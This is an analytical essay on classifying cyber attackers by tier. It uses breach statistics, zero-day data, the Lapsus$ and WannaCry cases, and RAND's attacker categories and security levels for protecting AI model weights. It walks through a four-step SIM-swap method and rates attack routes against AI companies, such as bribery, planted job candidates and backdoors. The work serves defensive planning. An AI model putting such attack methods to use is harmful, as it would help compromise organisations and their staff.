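The US telecommunications company Verizon collects incident records from almost a hundred contributors, including forensics firms, police forces and insurers. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches in the year to October 2025. To make these records comparable, Verizon uses the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing (VERIS), which describes each incident by its actors, their actions, the assets they affected and what happened to those assets.

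| Actor category | Who belongs to it | Examples of varieties |
|---|---|---|
| External | Anyone outside the organisation and its partners, including former employees | Organised criminal group, state-affiliated actor |
| Internal | Employees, contractors and interns | End user, system administrator |
| Partner | Suppliers and other business partners, if they initiate the incident themselves | – |

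Analysts then add a motive, such as financial gain or espionage. They would code the intruder at the hearing-aid company as external from the first day and add "state-affiliated" in June. They would also code the company's dismissed network administrator as external, because he no longer worked there when he deleted the designs. CERT, however, would count him as an insider.

Third parties played some part in 48% of the breaches, but partners hardly ever appear as actors. This is because a supplier that attackers only pass through does not count as the actor.

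Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if someone confirms that data reached an unauthorised party. Flooding a website with traffic usually doesn't qualify, so the hacktivists who dominated ENISA's incident count should mostly be missing from Verizon's breach figures.

### Who was behind the breaches

Outsiders were behind 88% of the breaches in the 2026 edition of Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR), and insiders were behind 12%, down from 18% a year earlier. The insiders include people who made honest mistakes. Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) attributes 87% of breaches by external actors to organised criminal groups and close to 15% to state-affiliated actors. Those two shares add up to more than 100% because one breach can involve several kinds of actor.

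Positive Technologies gives espionage as a motive in 13% of breaches in the 2026 edition, down from 17% in the previous edition (ASIS International, 2025). The number of espionage breaches rose, however, from at most about 2,070 of 12,195 breaches to about 2,360 of the 18,175 with a known motive, so the lower percentage doesn't mean that spies were less active.

The share of breaches caused by miscellaneous errors has also fallen, from 25% in the 2024 edition to 12% and then 8%. This may not mean that employees became more careful, because Verizon gained contributors and collected more data in bulk from ransomware groups and from publicly known extortion and espionage campaigns. Other breaches therefore make up a smaller share of the total.

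### How attackers get in, and how long they stay

Excluding errors and misuse by insiders, exploited software flaws were the first step in 31% of the breaches Verizon studied, up from 20% a year earlier. The share that began with stolen or guessed credentials fell from 22% to 13%, but about a third of that fall came from a change in the categories.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives almost the same share for exploits, 32%. Its sample is very different, drawn from Mandiant's own investigations of targeted attacks, so the agreement makes both figures more believable. Voice phishing, where the attacker talks to the victim by phone, came second at 11%. These shares cover only investigations in which Mandiant identified how the attacker got in, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026).

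Mandiant also measures dwell time, the period between a break-in and its detection. The median in 2025 was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean operatives who got jobs under false identities.

One group often breaks in and another takes over. The median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to SecurityWeek. This is probably because many of the first groups now install the second group's malware automatically. A single tier describes such an intrusion poorly, since the people who broke in may be much more or less skilled than the people who steal the data.

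### Simple methods in strong hands

North Korea is a reasonable test of the Defense Science Board's remark that higher-tier attackers use the lowest-level method that will work, because its groups have shown they can use zero-days. Google's annual review of zero-days, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), attributed five to North Korean groups in 2024 and none in 2025. Yet North Korea probably stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, and its operatives kept getting into companies by applying for jobs. Google may have missed some North Korean zero-days, but applying for jobs is still a simple method for a state that has more sophisticated ones.

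Charrier and colleagues found a similar pattern among Chinese espionage groups. More of them were exploiting flaws soon after the flaws became public, and the groups seemed to be sharing exploits. Attacking publicly known flaws works because victims are slow to install fixes. In Verizon's data, organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited. Attackers were exploiting nearly half of the flaws with recent activity almost every day, and 80% of the flaws exploited that often had entered the public catalogue before 2024.

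The same Chinese groups also used at least ten zero-days in 2025, mostly against networking and security devices that are difficult to monitor. This is harder to interpret because simpler methods may have failed, or the groups may never have tried them in order to stay hidden for longer. Almost any choice of method fits the prediction if "sufficient" can mean whatever the attacker needed at the time.

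The data support the weaker prediction that capable attackers sometimes use simple methods. They cannot show that capable attackers usually choose the simplest method available, because that would require knowing which other methods the attackers had and rejected.

### Who uses zero-days

Google counts a flaw as a zero-day if someone exploited it before a patch was publicly available.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
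|---|---|---|---|
| All exploited zero-days | 100 | 78 | 90 |
| Attributed to Chinese espionage groups | 12 | 5 | At least 10 |
| Attributed to financially motivated groups | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Google could attribute only 42 of the 90 zero-days exploited in 2025. It attributed 18 of those, the largest share, to companies that sell spyware and their customers, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). It was the first year in which Google attributed more zero-days to these companies than to traditional state espionage groups. Google counts each flaw separately, and breaking into a modern phone can take a chain of three or more, so the comparison exaggerates the spyware companies' lead if they needed more flaws per attack than the state groups did.

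A customer of a spyware company can use a zero-day without employing anyone who could find one. On the Defense Science Board's scale, this customer has a high-tier tool and possibly low-tier skill. The customer still needs money, and Google describes the buyers as high-paying.

Criminals use zero-days too, and Clop is the clearest example. Clop is an extortion brand used mainly by a group that Google calls FIN11. In late May 2023 its hackers began exploiting a previously unknown flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a program that organisations use to exchange large files. MOVEit servers had to be reachable from the internet, so the hackers could attack many of them in a few days. They copied the files stored there and generally left the victims' computers working. Progress Software, which makes MOVEit, soon released a patch, but this couldn't help organisations whose files the hackers had already copied.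 Clop then threatened to publish the files of any victim that didn't pay.

The MOVEit attack affected more than 2,000 organisations. Some had never used the software but lost data because a supplier, such as a payroll company, used it.

An attack on this scale lowers the cost per victim of using a zero-day. If finding the flaw and preparing the attack cost $1 million (an invented figure), then with 2,000 victims the cost is $500 each. A chain of bakeries might reasonably assume that nobody would use a zero-day against it, and still lose its payroll records in such an attack.

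MOVEit was one of several such cases. Charrier and colleagues saw FIN11 or associated clusters use zero-days in 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025. In the 2025 case, attackers were exploiting Oracle's E-Business Suite by August 9, weeks before a patch existed. Executives at many companies started receiving extortion emails in late September.

A zero-day also does not have to be technically impressive. The MOVEit flaw allowed SQL injection, a decades-old technique in which an attacker enters database commands into a field meant for ordinary text. Charrier and colleagues call such flaws "rudimentary avenues for initial access" and found them common in business products in 2025.

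The data contradict the prediction that only states use zero-days. They don't contradict the Defense Science Board's version, because Tier IV includes well-funded criminals, and Clop fits there. Google's figures can't show whether poorly funded attackers also use zero-days, because the figures don't include budgets and 48 of the 90 flaws have no known user.

Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first attacker the company has seen with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop. If AI makes flaws cheaper to find, a zero-day would become weaker evidence that an attacker has a large budget.

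### Lapsus$ and the damage a low tier can do

Lapsus$, a loose group that attacked dozens of well-known companies and government agencies from late 2021, is a well-documented counterexample to the prediction that damage rises with attacker tier. The fullest account is the *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts that studied major incidents. Lapsus$ had eight to ten known members, mainly in Britain and Brazil, and some were teenagers. A court later found that an 18-year-old from Oxford was a member and had leaked clips of an unreleased game while on bail, according to Lanterman (2023).

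The panel learned of no zero-days in any of the attacks it studied. One of the group's favourite methods was the SIM swap, which defeats security codes sent by text message:

1. The attacker collects basic details about an employee of the target company, for example by sending a phone company a fake emergency request that appears to come from the police.
2. The attacker takes over the account of someone who works for the phone company, or pays that person to help. Lapsus$ offered as much as $20,000 a week.
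3. Using the phone company's own tools, the attacker moves the employee's number to a SIM card that the attacker controls.
4. The attacker asks to reset the employee's password, and the code arrives on the attacker's phone.

Members of Lapsus$ and related groups also bought stolen passwords, impersonated staff in calls to help desks, and sent employees repeated login requests until somebody approved one. Once inside, they looked for carelessly stored credentials, and in one case found a spreadsheet of administrators' passwords.

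Lapsus$ mostly relied on other people's tools and known flaws but planned its own attacks, which puts it somewhere between Tiers I and II on the Defense Science Board's scale. This ranking undervalues the group's skills. Persuading a help desk to reset a password takes research, nerve and sometimes a second language, and the tiers don't measure any of these.

The damage was far greater than such a low tier suggests. Lapsus$ published about 37 gigabytes of one technology company's source code, covering more than 250 projects. An attack on Brazil's health ministry disabled the system that issued vaccination certificates and, according to reports the panel collected, deleted the national database of Covid-19 vaccinations. In another case, a member joined a victim's screen-sharing session while staff were responding to the attack and deleted files as they watched.

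Yet the group's limits also reduced the damage. The panel found that these attackers sometimes took whatever data was easiest to reach and missed more valuable data. At least once, they boasted publicly while still copying files, and the victim cut off their access. The FBI found no evidence that anyone had paid Lapsus$ a ransom, although other experts told the panel that some victims had. A disciplined spy with the same access would probably have stayed quiet and taken more.

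Lapsus$ is therefore a counterexample to the strict rule that damage rises with tier, but we can't tell from the data whether it does on average. Verizon reports a median ransom payment of $139,875, but a ransom is only part of a victim's loss, and 69% of ransomware victims in its data paid nothing. Losses from espionage are even harder to estimate. If a competitor launches a similar hearing aid three years after a company's designs were stolen, the company cannot easily work out how many sales it lost to the theft.

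Comparisons also depend on what is counted. An attack like the one on MOVEit can add a separate entry for every victim to a collection of breaches, but it adds only one zero-day to Google's count.

### Breaches that never reach the data

Breach data include only the breaches that someone discovered, and some kinds are much easier to discover than others. Ransomware was involved in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's data, and its victims find out because the attacker demands payment. Spies try to stay hidden, and the median of 122 days for espionage covers only intrusions that somebody eventually found, so the true figure is probably higher.

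The effect on the totals could be large. Let *o* be the observed share of breaches by states, *d*ₛ the fraction of states' breaches that reach the data, and *d*ₒ the fraction of everyone else's that do. The true share is

(*o* / *d*ₛ) / (*o* / *d*ₛ + (1 − *o*) / *d*ₒ).

Verizon's observed share is about 15%. If 90% of other attackers' breaches reach the data, the true share would be:

| States' breaches that reach the data | True share of breaches by states |
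|---|---|
| 90% | 15% |
| 30% | 35% |
| 10% | 61% |

Nobody knows which row is closest, because the missing breaches are the ones that nobody has found.

Breach data also omit the attacker type in some cases where attribution is difficult. Verizon's breakdown of external actors covers 16,491 breaches, but outsiders were behind roughly 19,700, so about one in six has no recorded actor type. The Cyber Safety Review Board had the same difficulty with Lapsus$, whose membership overlapped with that of other groups, and it decided not to attribute individual attacks conclusively.

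Attribution can also be circular. If analysts treat sophistication as evidence that a state is responsible, they will tend to classify a state's phishing emails as crime and its zero-day exploits as espionage. The resulting statistics would make states look sophisticated even if most of their attacks were simple.

Each collection also depends on who supplies the data. Mandiant sees organisations that hire it after a targeted attack, and few small firms do. Insurers see the losses their policies cover. Verizon's mixture of contributors reduces the influence of any one of them, but they all depend on somebody noticing the breach.

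Breach notification laws also affect which incidents enter the data. Most of these laws concern personal data, so a hospital that loses patient records usually has to report the loss. The hearing-aid company lost only designs, and in many places it could legally have kept quiet. The Cyber Safety Review Board complained of chronic underreporting by companies, and some known victims of Lapsus$ declined to take part in its review.

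### The view of the highest tiers

These gaps matter most for the Defense Science Board's Tiers V and VI, whose members create vulnerabilities and have the resources to hide them well. Every zero-day in Google's 2025 figures now has a patch, so the figures exclude any flaw that attackers are still using in secret. If a state planted a flaw in a product and someone later found it, the flaw might look like a programmer's mistake and be counted as an ordinary zero-day.

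Breach data can show that a top-tier attacker has done something at least once, but not how often such attackers break in, what methods they normally use or how much they have taken. For example, the first bugged typewriters reached American diplomats in the Soviet Union in 1976, but a survey of known breaches in 1980 would have missed them because no one had yet found the bugs. The data also contain too few failed attacks to show which defences, if any, have kept these attackers out.

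## Does defending against one tier cover the tiers below it?

With so few failed attacks on record, a planner who picks a tier and builds to it has to rely on an argument, which tiered requirements rarely spell out:

1. Attackers fall into a single order, from weakest to strongest.
2. Attackers in each tier can do everything that attackers in lower tiers can.
3. Attackers stay in their tier long enough for a defender to plan around it.
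4. Defences that stop one tier also stop the tiers below it.

If all four premises hold, the planner only has to choose the strongest tier worth preparing for and buy the matching defences.

### Skill against access

Suppose the hearing-aid company is worried about three people. One is a freelance researcher who finds zero-days but has no connection to the company, another is its own network administrator, and the third is a teenager with downloaded tools. A consultant rates each of them out of ten:

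| Attacker | Skill | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 9 | 2 |
| Administrator | 3 | 8 |
| Teenager | 2 | 1 |

One attacker dominates another if it is at least as strong in every respect and stronger in at least one. The researcher and the administrator both dominate the teenager, but neither dominates the other. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order because it leaves some pairs unranked.

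To rank all three on one scale, the consultant has to decide how much skill matters relative to access. If skill gets a weight of *w* and access gets 1 − *w*, the researcher scores 2 + 7*w* and the administrator 8 − 5*w*. The researcher ranks higher only if *w* is more than one half. Adding the ratings this way also assumes that the steps on each are equal. The right weight depends on the target. Skill matters more for a server that anyone can reach over the internet, and access matters more for a disk in a locked room, so the same company might need a different ranking for each.

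Attackers who are strong in one way are often strong in others. A government that can hire hundreds of programmers can also bribe an employee, and hardly anyone would rank it below a teenager. A scale with a few wide tiers may be accurate for most such comparisons. *Cyber Threat Metrics* (Mateski, Trevino and colleagues, 2012) accepted that no single metric was likely to describe a threat fully. It still recommended Sandia's eight-level matrix for assessing threats to US federal agencies, partly because different analysts needed to produce comparable results.

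But in three of the matrix's seven pairs of neighbouring levels (2 and 3, 4 and 5, 6 and 7), neither level matches or exceeds the other on every attribute. For example, a Level 4 attacker is stealthier and knows more about computers than a Level 5 attacker, but the Level 5 attacker will risk more to reach its goal.

The administrator fits even worse. Suppose he has medium intensity, stealth and knowledge, works alone, and prepares for several months. He then matches Level 6 on six of the seven attributes, so the rule of choosing the most similar level puts him there. The seventh attribute is access, which is his one great advantage but is low at Level 6. A company that prepared for Level 6 would therefore be preparing for an attacker with much less access than he has.

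### What attackers can do and what they will spend

The second premise is nearly always true of software tools, since anyone who can write a new exploit can also download an old one. RAND makes a similar assumption when it calls its categories for protecting AI models monotonic.

Strong attackers do use simple tools. In his 2016 talk *Disrupting Nation State Hackers*, Rob Joyce, who led the NSA's hacking unit, told network defenders that states do not commonly rely on zero-days. The Register (2016) quotes him as saying that against a big corporate network, "persistence and focus will get you in without a zero day". Government Technology's *NSA's Hacker-in-Chief Offers Cyberprotection Advice* reports that he considered spear-phishing and SQL injection more likely. Joyce had some reason to play down his agency's secret exploits, but the breach data also show states using simple methods.

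The premise that attackers in a higher tier can do everything those in lower tiers can is weaker for abilities that don't come from software. An intelligence service may employ hundreds of programmers but nobody who can call a help desk and pass for a local employee, which members of Lapsus$ did well.

Whether an attacker is willing to use a capability also matters. A zero-day loses much of its value once the vendor learns of it and releases a patch. Suppose a foreign intelligence service values a secret exploit at $1 million and thinks each use has a 5% chance of exposing it. Each use then has an expected cost of $50,000, plus staff costs. The service might accept that to get into a defence ministry, but not to steal hearing-aid designs worth $20,000 to it. For the designs, it would try phishing instead, and might give up if that failed.

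The Australian Signals Directorate, a government intelligence and security agency, takes this into account in its advice on eight basic defences. These are patching applications, patching operating systems, requiring more than a password to log in, limiting administrators' privileges, allowing only approved programs to run, restricting macros in Microsoft Office, tightening the settings of programs such as browsers, and keeping backups. Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017), in its version of November 2023, grades these defences from Maturity Level Zero to Maturity Level Three:

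| Maturity level | Attackers it is meant for |
|---|---|
| One | Use widely available tools and look for any victim with a common weakness |
| Two | Choose victims more selectively and put more time into a target and into making their tools work |
| Three | Depend much less on public tools and will work around a particular victim's defences |

The agency notes that an attacker with advanced methods may use them on one target and basic methods on another. It therefore tells organisations to decide which methods and what degree of targeting they want to withstand, rather than which attackers.

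A weaker attacker can also be more destructive than a stronger one because he is more willing to do damage. A spy who could wipe every computer in the company will usually prefer to stay hidden, while a teenager who wants attention may wipe whatever he can reach. If the company plans only for what the spy would do, it may not keep backups.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The third premise failed quickly in 2017. The NSA had found a flaw in how Windows shares files over a network. According to Wikipedia's *WannaCry ransomware attack*, the agency wrote an exploit called EternalBlue instead of telling Microsoft about the flaw. Someone then obtained the exploit, probably by stealing it from the NSA.

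emptywheel's *In Media Res* (2018), a blog post about an FBI affidavit, gives the sequence that followed:

| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 8 | A group called the Shadow Brokers offers to auction files that the NSA knows include the exploit |
| March 14 | Microsoft releases a patch |
| April 15 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| April 18 and 23 | RiskSense, a security company, publishes a version that it has reverse engineered |
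| April 23 to May 12 | Someone repeatedly visits RiskSense's site from an internet address linked to the North Korean group Lazarus |
| May 12 | WannaCry, a piece of ransomware, spreads around the world using RiskSense's version |

The post criticises the FBI for omitting the first two events. The visits to RiskSense's site fit well with what WannaCry contained, but they do not prove that Lazarus copied the exploit there.

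WannaCry existed before the leak, which allows an unusually direct comparison of its spread with and without the exploit. Symantec's *WannaCry ransomware attacks show strong links to Lazarus group* describes a version used from February to April that was almost identical to the May version except in how it spread. The attackers relied on backdoors and stolen passwords, CyberScoop reported, and seem to have installed the ransomware by hand, according to The Hill's *Symantec increasingly confident ransomware attack linked to North Korea*. The first known victim had just over 100 infected computers, and analysts later found at least five more affected organisations, according to International Business Times' *Symantec cyber sleuths*. In May, with the exploit added, WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the UK National Audit Office's *Investigation*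 (2017).

Lazarus probably did not become much more skilled in those four weeks, but it could now do far more damage. The exploit had not passed from a state to a beginner, though, as the US Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* describes Lazarus as a government-sponsored team. A beginner could also have downloaded RiskSense's version, but turning it into a working worm would have taken more skill.

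Capability spreads from higher tiers to lower ones because finding a flaw and writing a reliable exploit takes a lot of work, while copying the exploit takes almost none once a thief or a well-meaning researcher has published it. The Defense Science Board acknowledged that low-tier attackers can use some very sophisticated tools that others have developed and exposed.

Some capabilities spread much more slowly because they depend on people, such as a customs officer who will let a bugged typewriter through or the staff to run fifty such operations at once, and can't be downloaded. The third premise is therefore more reliable for Tiers V and VI than for Tiers III and IV, whose advantage lies mostly in code.

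A defender can also revise the plan. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model FAQ* (2025) explains that the agency updates the levels as it learns of new methods, and urges organisations to use the latest version. Even a yearly update would have been too slow for EternalBlue. A better safeguard is a rule triggered by events, such as the Level One requirement to patch internet-facing servers' operating systems within 48 hours if a working exploit exists.

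### X-rays and an unpatched server

The fourth premise is true of some defences. A company that allows only approved programs to run can block malware that a state wrote specifically for the attack as well as malware that a teenager downloaded.

If each tier can carry out every attack available to the tiers below it, then a defence that stops everything tier 4 can do also stops everything tiers 1 to 3 can do. But no product stops everything tier 4 can do. Products sold as protection against advanced attackers often deal with the attacks that tier 4 can carry out and tier 3 cannot. Such a product may stop none of the attacks available to tier 3.

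For example, suppose the hearing-aid company's managers read about Project GUNMAN and pay a laboratory to X-ray every new computer. The X-rays might catch a bugged circuit board, but they would do nothing about the clerk's password or the file server that the company has not patched for four months. The intelligence service would get in as before, with simple methods like those that worked well for the Department of Defense's red teams. Joyce advised companies worried about state hackers to make automatic patching the norm.

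Advanced protection can make basic defenses harder to maintain. A company that disconnects its design network from the internet also cuts it off from automatic updates. If staff fall behind on transferring patches by hand, an infected flash drive may do more damage there than on a connected network.

WannaCry shows how much basic measures such as patching can achieve. Every infected organisation in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) had unpatched or unsupported Windows systems, according to Computing's *NHS could have avoided WannaCry simply by patching Windows 7*. The National Audit Office found that the health service's technology body, NHS Digital, had issued critical alerts about patching in March and April. The attack caused 19,500 medical appointments to be cancelled and forced five hospitals to divert ambulances, Hern (2017) reported in *NHS could have avoided WannaCry hack with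 'basic IT security', says report*.

The current Maturity Level One gives organisations a month to patch the operating systems of ordinary office computers, and requires them to replace systems the vendor no longer supports. A hospital that followed these rules in 2017 would have installed Microsoft's patch by April 14, four weeks before the attack. The lowest level of a basic standard would probably have stopped an exploit from one of the world's most capable agencies, because by then the flaw was public and a patch was available.

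### When a rough order is enough

Tiers can still be useful if each level includes everything required at the levels below. A company at Maturity Level Three then has all the defences of Maturity Level One, whether or not its attackers can be ranked in a clear order.

The Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to reach the same level in all eight defences before moving up. WA SOC's *Essential Eight Assessment Process Guide 2022* (2022), from the Western Australian government, explains that an organisation that does not meet Level One is at Level Zero. According to *Essential Eight*, a guide by the technology company AC3, the lowest of the eight scores sets the overall level. Suppose the hearing-aid company reaches Level Three in seven defences but Level Zero in patching operating systems. Its average is about 2.6, but its overall level is zero. The managers can raise the overall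 level only by fixing the server.

A similar approach can deal with attackers whom nobody can rank against each other. Suppose the consultant defines three tiers, with maximum ratings of 3, 6 and 9 for both skill and access, and puts each attacker in the lowest tier that covers both their ratings. The researcher (skill 9, access 2) and the administrator (skill 3, access 8) both go in the top tier. The consultant doesn't have to decide which is stronger, because the defences for that tier must protect against both high skill and high access. The drawback is that a company that fears only its administrator would also pay for protection against zero-days.

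A rough order may be acceptable for budgeting. With cumulative levels, a planner who misjudges the attacker by one tier will spend somewhat too much or stop somewhat too soon, but will not skip the basics. A rough order can also be enough for communication. An intelligence agency using Duggan and colleagues' levels can warn a power company to "prepare for Level 4", provided both have the same table.

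Several conditions have to hold, however:

- **Exceptions must be rare.** The Australian model allows an organisation to meet a level despite some approved exceptions, so a company could in principle reach Level One with an old server on its list of exceptions.
- **Attackers who don't fit the scale need separate requirements.** Maturity Level One stops ordinary accounts from deleting backups, but it does not stop an administrator from doing so.
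- **Someone must revise the levels as tools spread**, and rules such as the 48-hour limit have to cover the time between revisions.
- **The planner must consider what attackers would spend on this particular target**, not only what they could do.
- **Nobody should treat the level as a guarantee.** The Australian Signals Directorate warns that even Level Three will not stop attackers who are willing and able to invest enough time, money and effort.

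## How attacker tiers were adapted to protect AI model weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its time, can have terabytes of weights. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024, estimates that running a copy of a model costs less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief who copies the weights therefore gets the model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train and can use it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and the developer cannot get the copy back.

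Sella Nevo and five co-authors wrote *Securing AI Model Weights* for RAND, a non-profit US research organisation, to give AI companies and policymakers a shared way of discussing how much security a model needs. They sort attacks into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and define five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at each level should withstand attacks in the category with the same number.

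### Five sizes of operation

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure | Access at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | None |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal | None |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major | None |
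| OC3, insider threats | An insider, with much less expertise | Not specified | Much less | Not specified | Significant |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast, plus state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Not specified |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level, developed over decades, plus state resources | Developed over decades |

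RAND (2024) describes the attacker categories as thresholds along a continuum. It also calls them monotonic, meaning each category includes the capacities of all those below it. The category names are only examples, and the definitions take precedence over them.

The budgets do not fit the staffing very well. A $10 million budget for a hundred people working for a year comes to $100,000 each, which would barely cover many specialists' pay, leaving little for equipment. OC3 allows the same amount per person for only several months of work. The definitions don't specify whether the budget includes salaries, so two analysts could produce very different cost estimates for the same operation.

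### How the categories compare with the Defense Science Board's tiers

Both scales run from amateurs to the most capable states, but they line up only roughly:

| RAND category | Closest tiers | Where they do not line up |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | I | OC1 also covers experienced hackers who attack at random, while Tier I covers only people who rely on others' tools and plans |
| OC2 | II, part of III | A lone hacker who finds zero-days and sells nothing fits OC2 but none of the tiers |
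| OC3 | III, and the criminals in IV | OC3 includes insiders, who have no natural tier |
| OC4 | The states in IV, and routine work by V and VI | The top nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, a scale that the Defense Science Board associates with Tier VI |
| OC5 | V and VI | OC5 depends on the size of one operation, Tier V on the ability to create vulnerabilities, and Tier VI on running many operations and combining them with other state powers |

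The two cost figures also measure different things. The Defense Science Board's figure, in the billions of dollars, is the cost of becoming a top-tier attacker, while RAND's $1 billion is the most an OC5 operation spends on a single target, not counting what the state has already spent on infrastructure.

### What RAND borrowed

The chapter that defines the categories cites only one source, version 2.0 of STIX (2017), and cites it for some of the ways attackers vary, such as funding, expertise and workforce size. RAND notes that STIX describes these qualitatively, so the headcounts and budgets must have come from elsewhere. RAND developed the categories in consultation with experts.

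RAND's OC1 to OC5 categories resemble the Defense Science Board's tiers, but no borrowing is documented. The definitions of OC1 to OC5 contain none of the Board's wording, and the notes to RAND's chapters on the categories and the security levels do not cite the Board. The tiers may still have influenced RAND indirectly, because a later version of STIX reused the Board's wording.

Sandia's 2007 matrix is a closer match to RAND's categories in one respect, because it also counted technical staff in ones, tens and hundreds and measured preparation in periods from days to decades. The chapter on the categories does not cite it either, and two teams describing the size of an operation could easily have chosen the same measures independently. Sandia left out money because its value changes over time, which will also make the dollar limits in RAND's categories outdated.

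The influence of other standards is clearer in RAND's chapter on security levels, which names IEC 62443, FIPS 140-3 and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, a graded standard for securing how software is built) as frameworks that favour concrete requirements over flexibility. RAND places its own levels closer to these than to NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, which leaves each organisation to define what it needs. IEC 62443 also defines its levels by the attacker, but RAND does not say it took the idea from there.

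Some requirements come directly from other graded schemes. SL4 requires SLSA Level 3 for all software. SL1 to SL4 also use the four stages of a maturity model from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, with one stage for each level.

One of the two storage options at SL5 keeps the weights inside a tamperproof enclosure that conforms to "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6". FIPS 140-3 has only four levels, so this borrowed requirement is impossible to meet as written. RAND probably meant Level 4, the highest. It also says that conforming to the standard may not be enough and recommends asking national security agencies for guidance.

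### Operations instead of actors

The Defense Science Board ranked attackers, so it had to warn that strong ones often use simple methods. RAND avoids much of this problem by ranking individual operations instead. The theft from the hearing-aid company would probably count as OC2, even though a foreign intelligence service was behind it, because it took a few weeks and used a phishing email and a known flaw. The same service could run an OC5 operation against an AI company in the same month.

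A planner using these categories has to estimate what resources an attacker would commit to a particular target. That is a better question than how strong the attacker is in general, but the answer is hard to check. For example, a company that finds a phishing email can't see whether one person or a hundred worked on the operation.

Spending on an operation is also hard to define when the attacker already owns the tools. RAND gives the example of a Chrome exploit that might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has the exploit can reuse it for much less, so even an operation with an OC2 budget could include it. The infrastructure column is supposed to account for this, but the definitions don't put a value on infrastructure.

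### Insiders alongside crime syndicates

At OC3, the scale groups attackers by the cost of stopping them rather than by their capabilities. The category includes both a gang of ten professional hackers and a disgruntled researcher working alone. RAND argues that robust defence against either requires comparable investment, although the specific measures only partly overlap.

That makes sense for budgeting. Like the top tier in the consultant's scheme for the hearing-aid company, SL3 includes every measure needed against either kind of attacker, even if a company fears only one.

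SL2 leaves insiders out of its threat model, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company at SL2 could therefore be well protected against a professional hacker while having almost no protection against its own administrator.

The claim that attackers grow more capable with each category is also harder to defend when insiders are included. A senior researcher may already have access to the weights when a theft begins. An OC4 operation has far more people and money, but may still have to find someone with that access and persuade them to help.

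### What happened to intent and accidents

RAND's category definitions don't include motive, so they avoid the Tier III problem, where a hacker's classification depends on whether she sells what she steals. RAND can leave motive out because it considers only one goal, stealing the weights.

Intent still matters somewhat, because the scores for each type of attack depend partly on whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the costs and risks. Targeting also still matters in the lower categories, where a capable hacking group counts as OC2 if it attacks without a particular target or gives the attack a low priority.

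An employee who publishes the weights by mistake fits none of RAND's five categories, because the employee has no budget or plan and isn't attempting a theft. RAND does include mistakes that an attacker could exploit, such as misconfigured systems and forgotten copies of sensitive data, and its security levels require training to prevent some of them. But a company that used only the five categories to list its risks could overlook an accidental leak, which NIST's worksheet for accidents would include.

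### Feasibility as probability

RAND identified 38 types of attack that could lead to the theft of weights. Experts then helped to estimate how likely one operation from each category would be to succeed with each type. The scores correspond to ranges of probability:

| Score | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 20% |
| 2 | 20–40% |
| 3 | 40–60% |
| 4 | 60–80% |
| 5 | More than 80% |

These ranges make the scores more informative than NIST's "highly likely", and unlike tier numbers, they are evenly spaced. The scores for six of the 38 types show how the categories differ:

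| Type of attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising services and equipment the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Planting a backdoor in an access control system | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

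The table's bribery row gives an OC1 or OC2 operation at most a 20% chance of success, an OC3 or OC4 operation 60–80%, and an OC5 operation more than 80%. Money probably explains part of the jump at OC3. Lapsus$ offered phone company staff up to $20,000 a week, twice the entire budget of an OC2 operation.

RAND points out that each score covers a single operation and that the total chance of success rises with more attempts. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20% per attempt. At 20%, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. At 10% it is 65%, and at 2% it is 18%. A score of 1 can therefore cover attacks at which ten amateurs would probably all fail, as well as attacks at which at least one of them would probably succeed.

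Real attempts are rarely independent. If a company's staff are loyal and well paid, all ten bribes may fail for the same reason. If attackers learn from one another, the later attempts may have a better chance than the first.

Repeated attempts matter because RAND uses the scores to help decide which defences belong at each security level. RAND starts by placing a defence against a type of attack at the lowest level whose matching attacker category scores above 1. Under this rule, defences against bribery first appear at SL3, but a company that expects many small-time attackers to approach its staff has reason to introduce these defences earlier.

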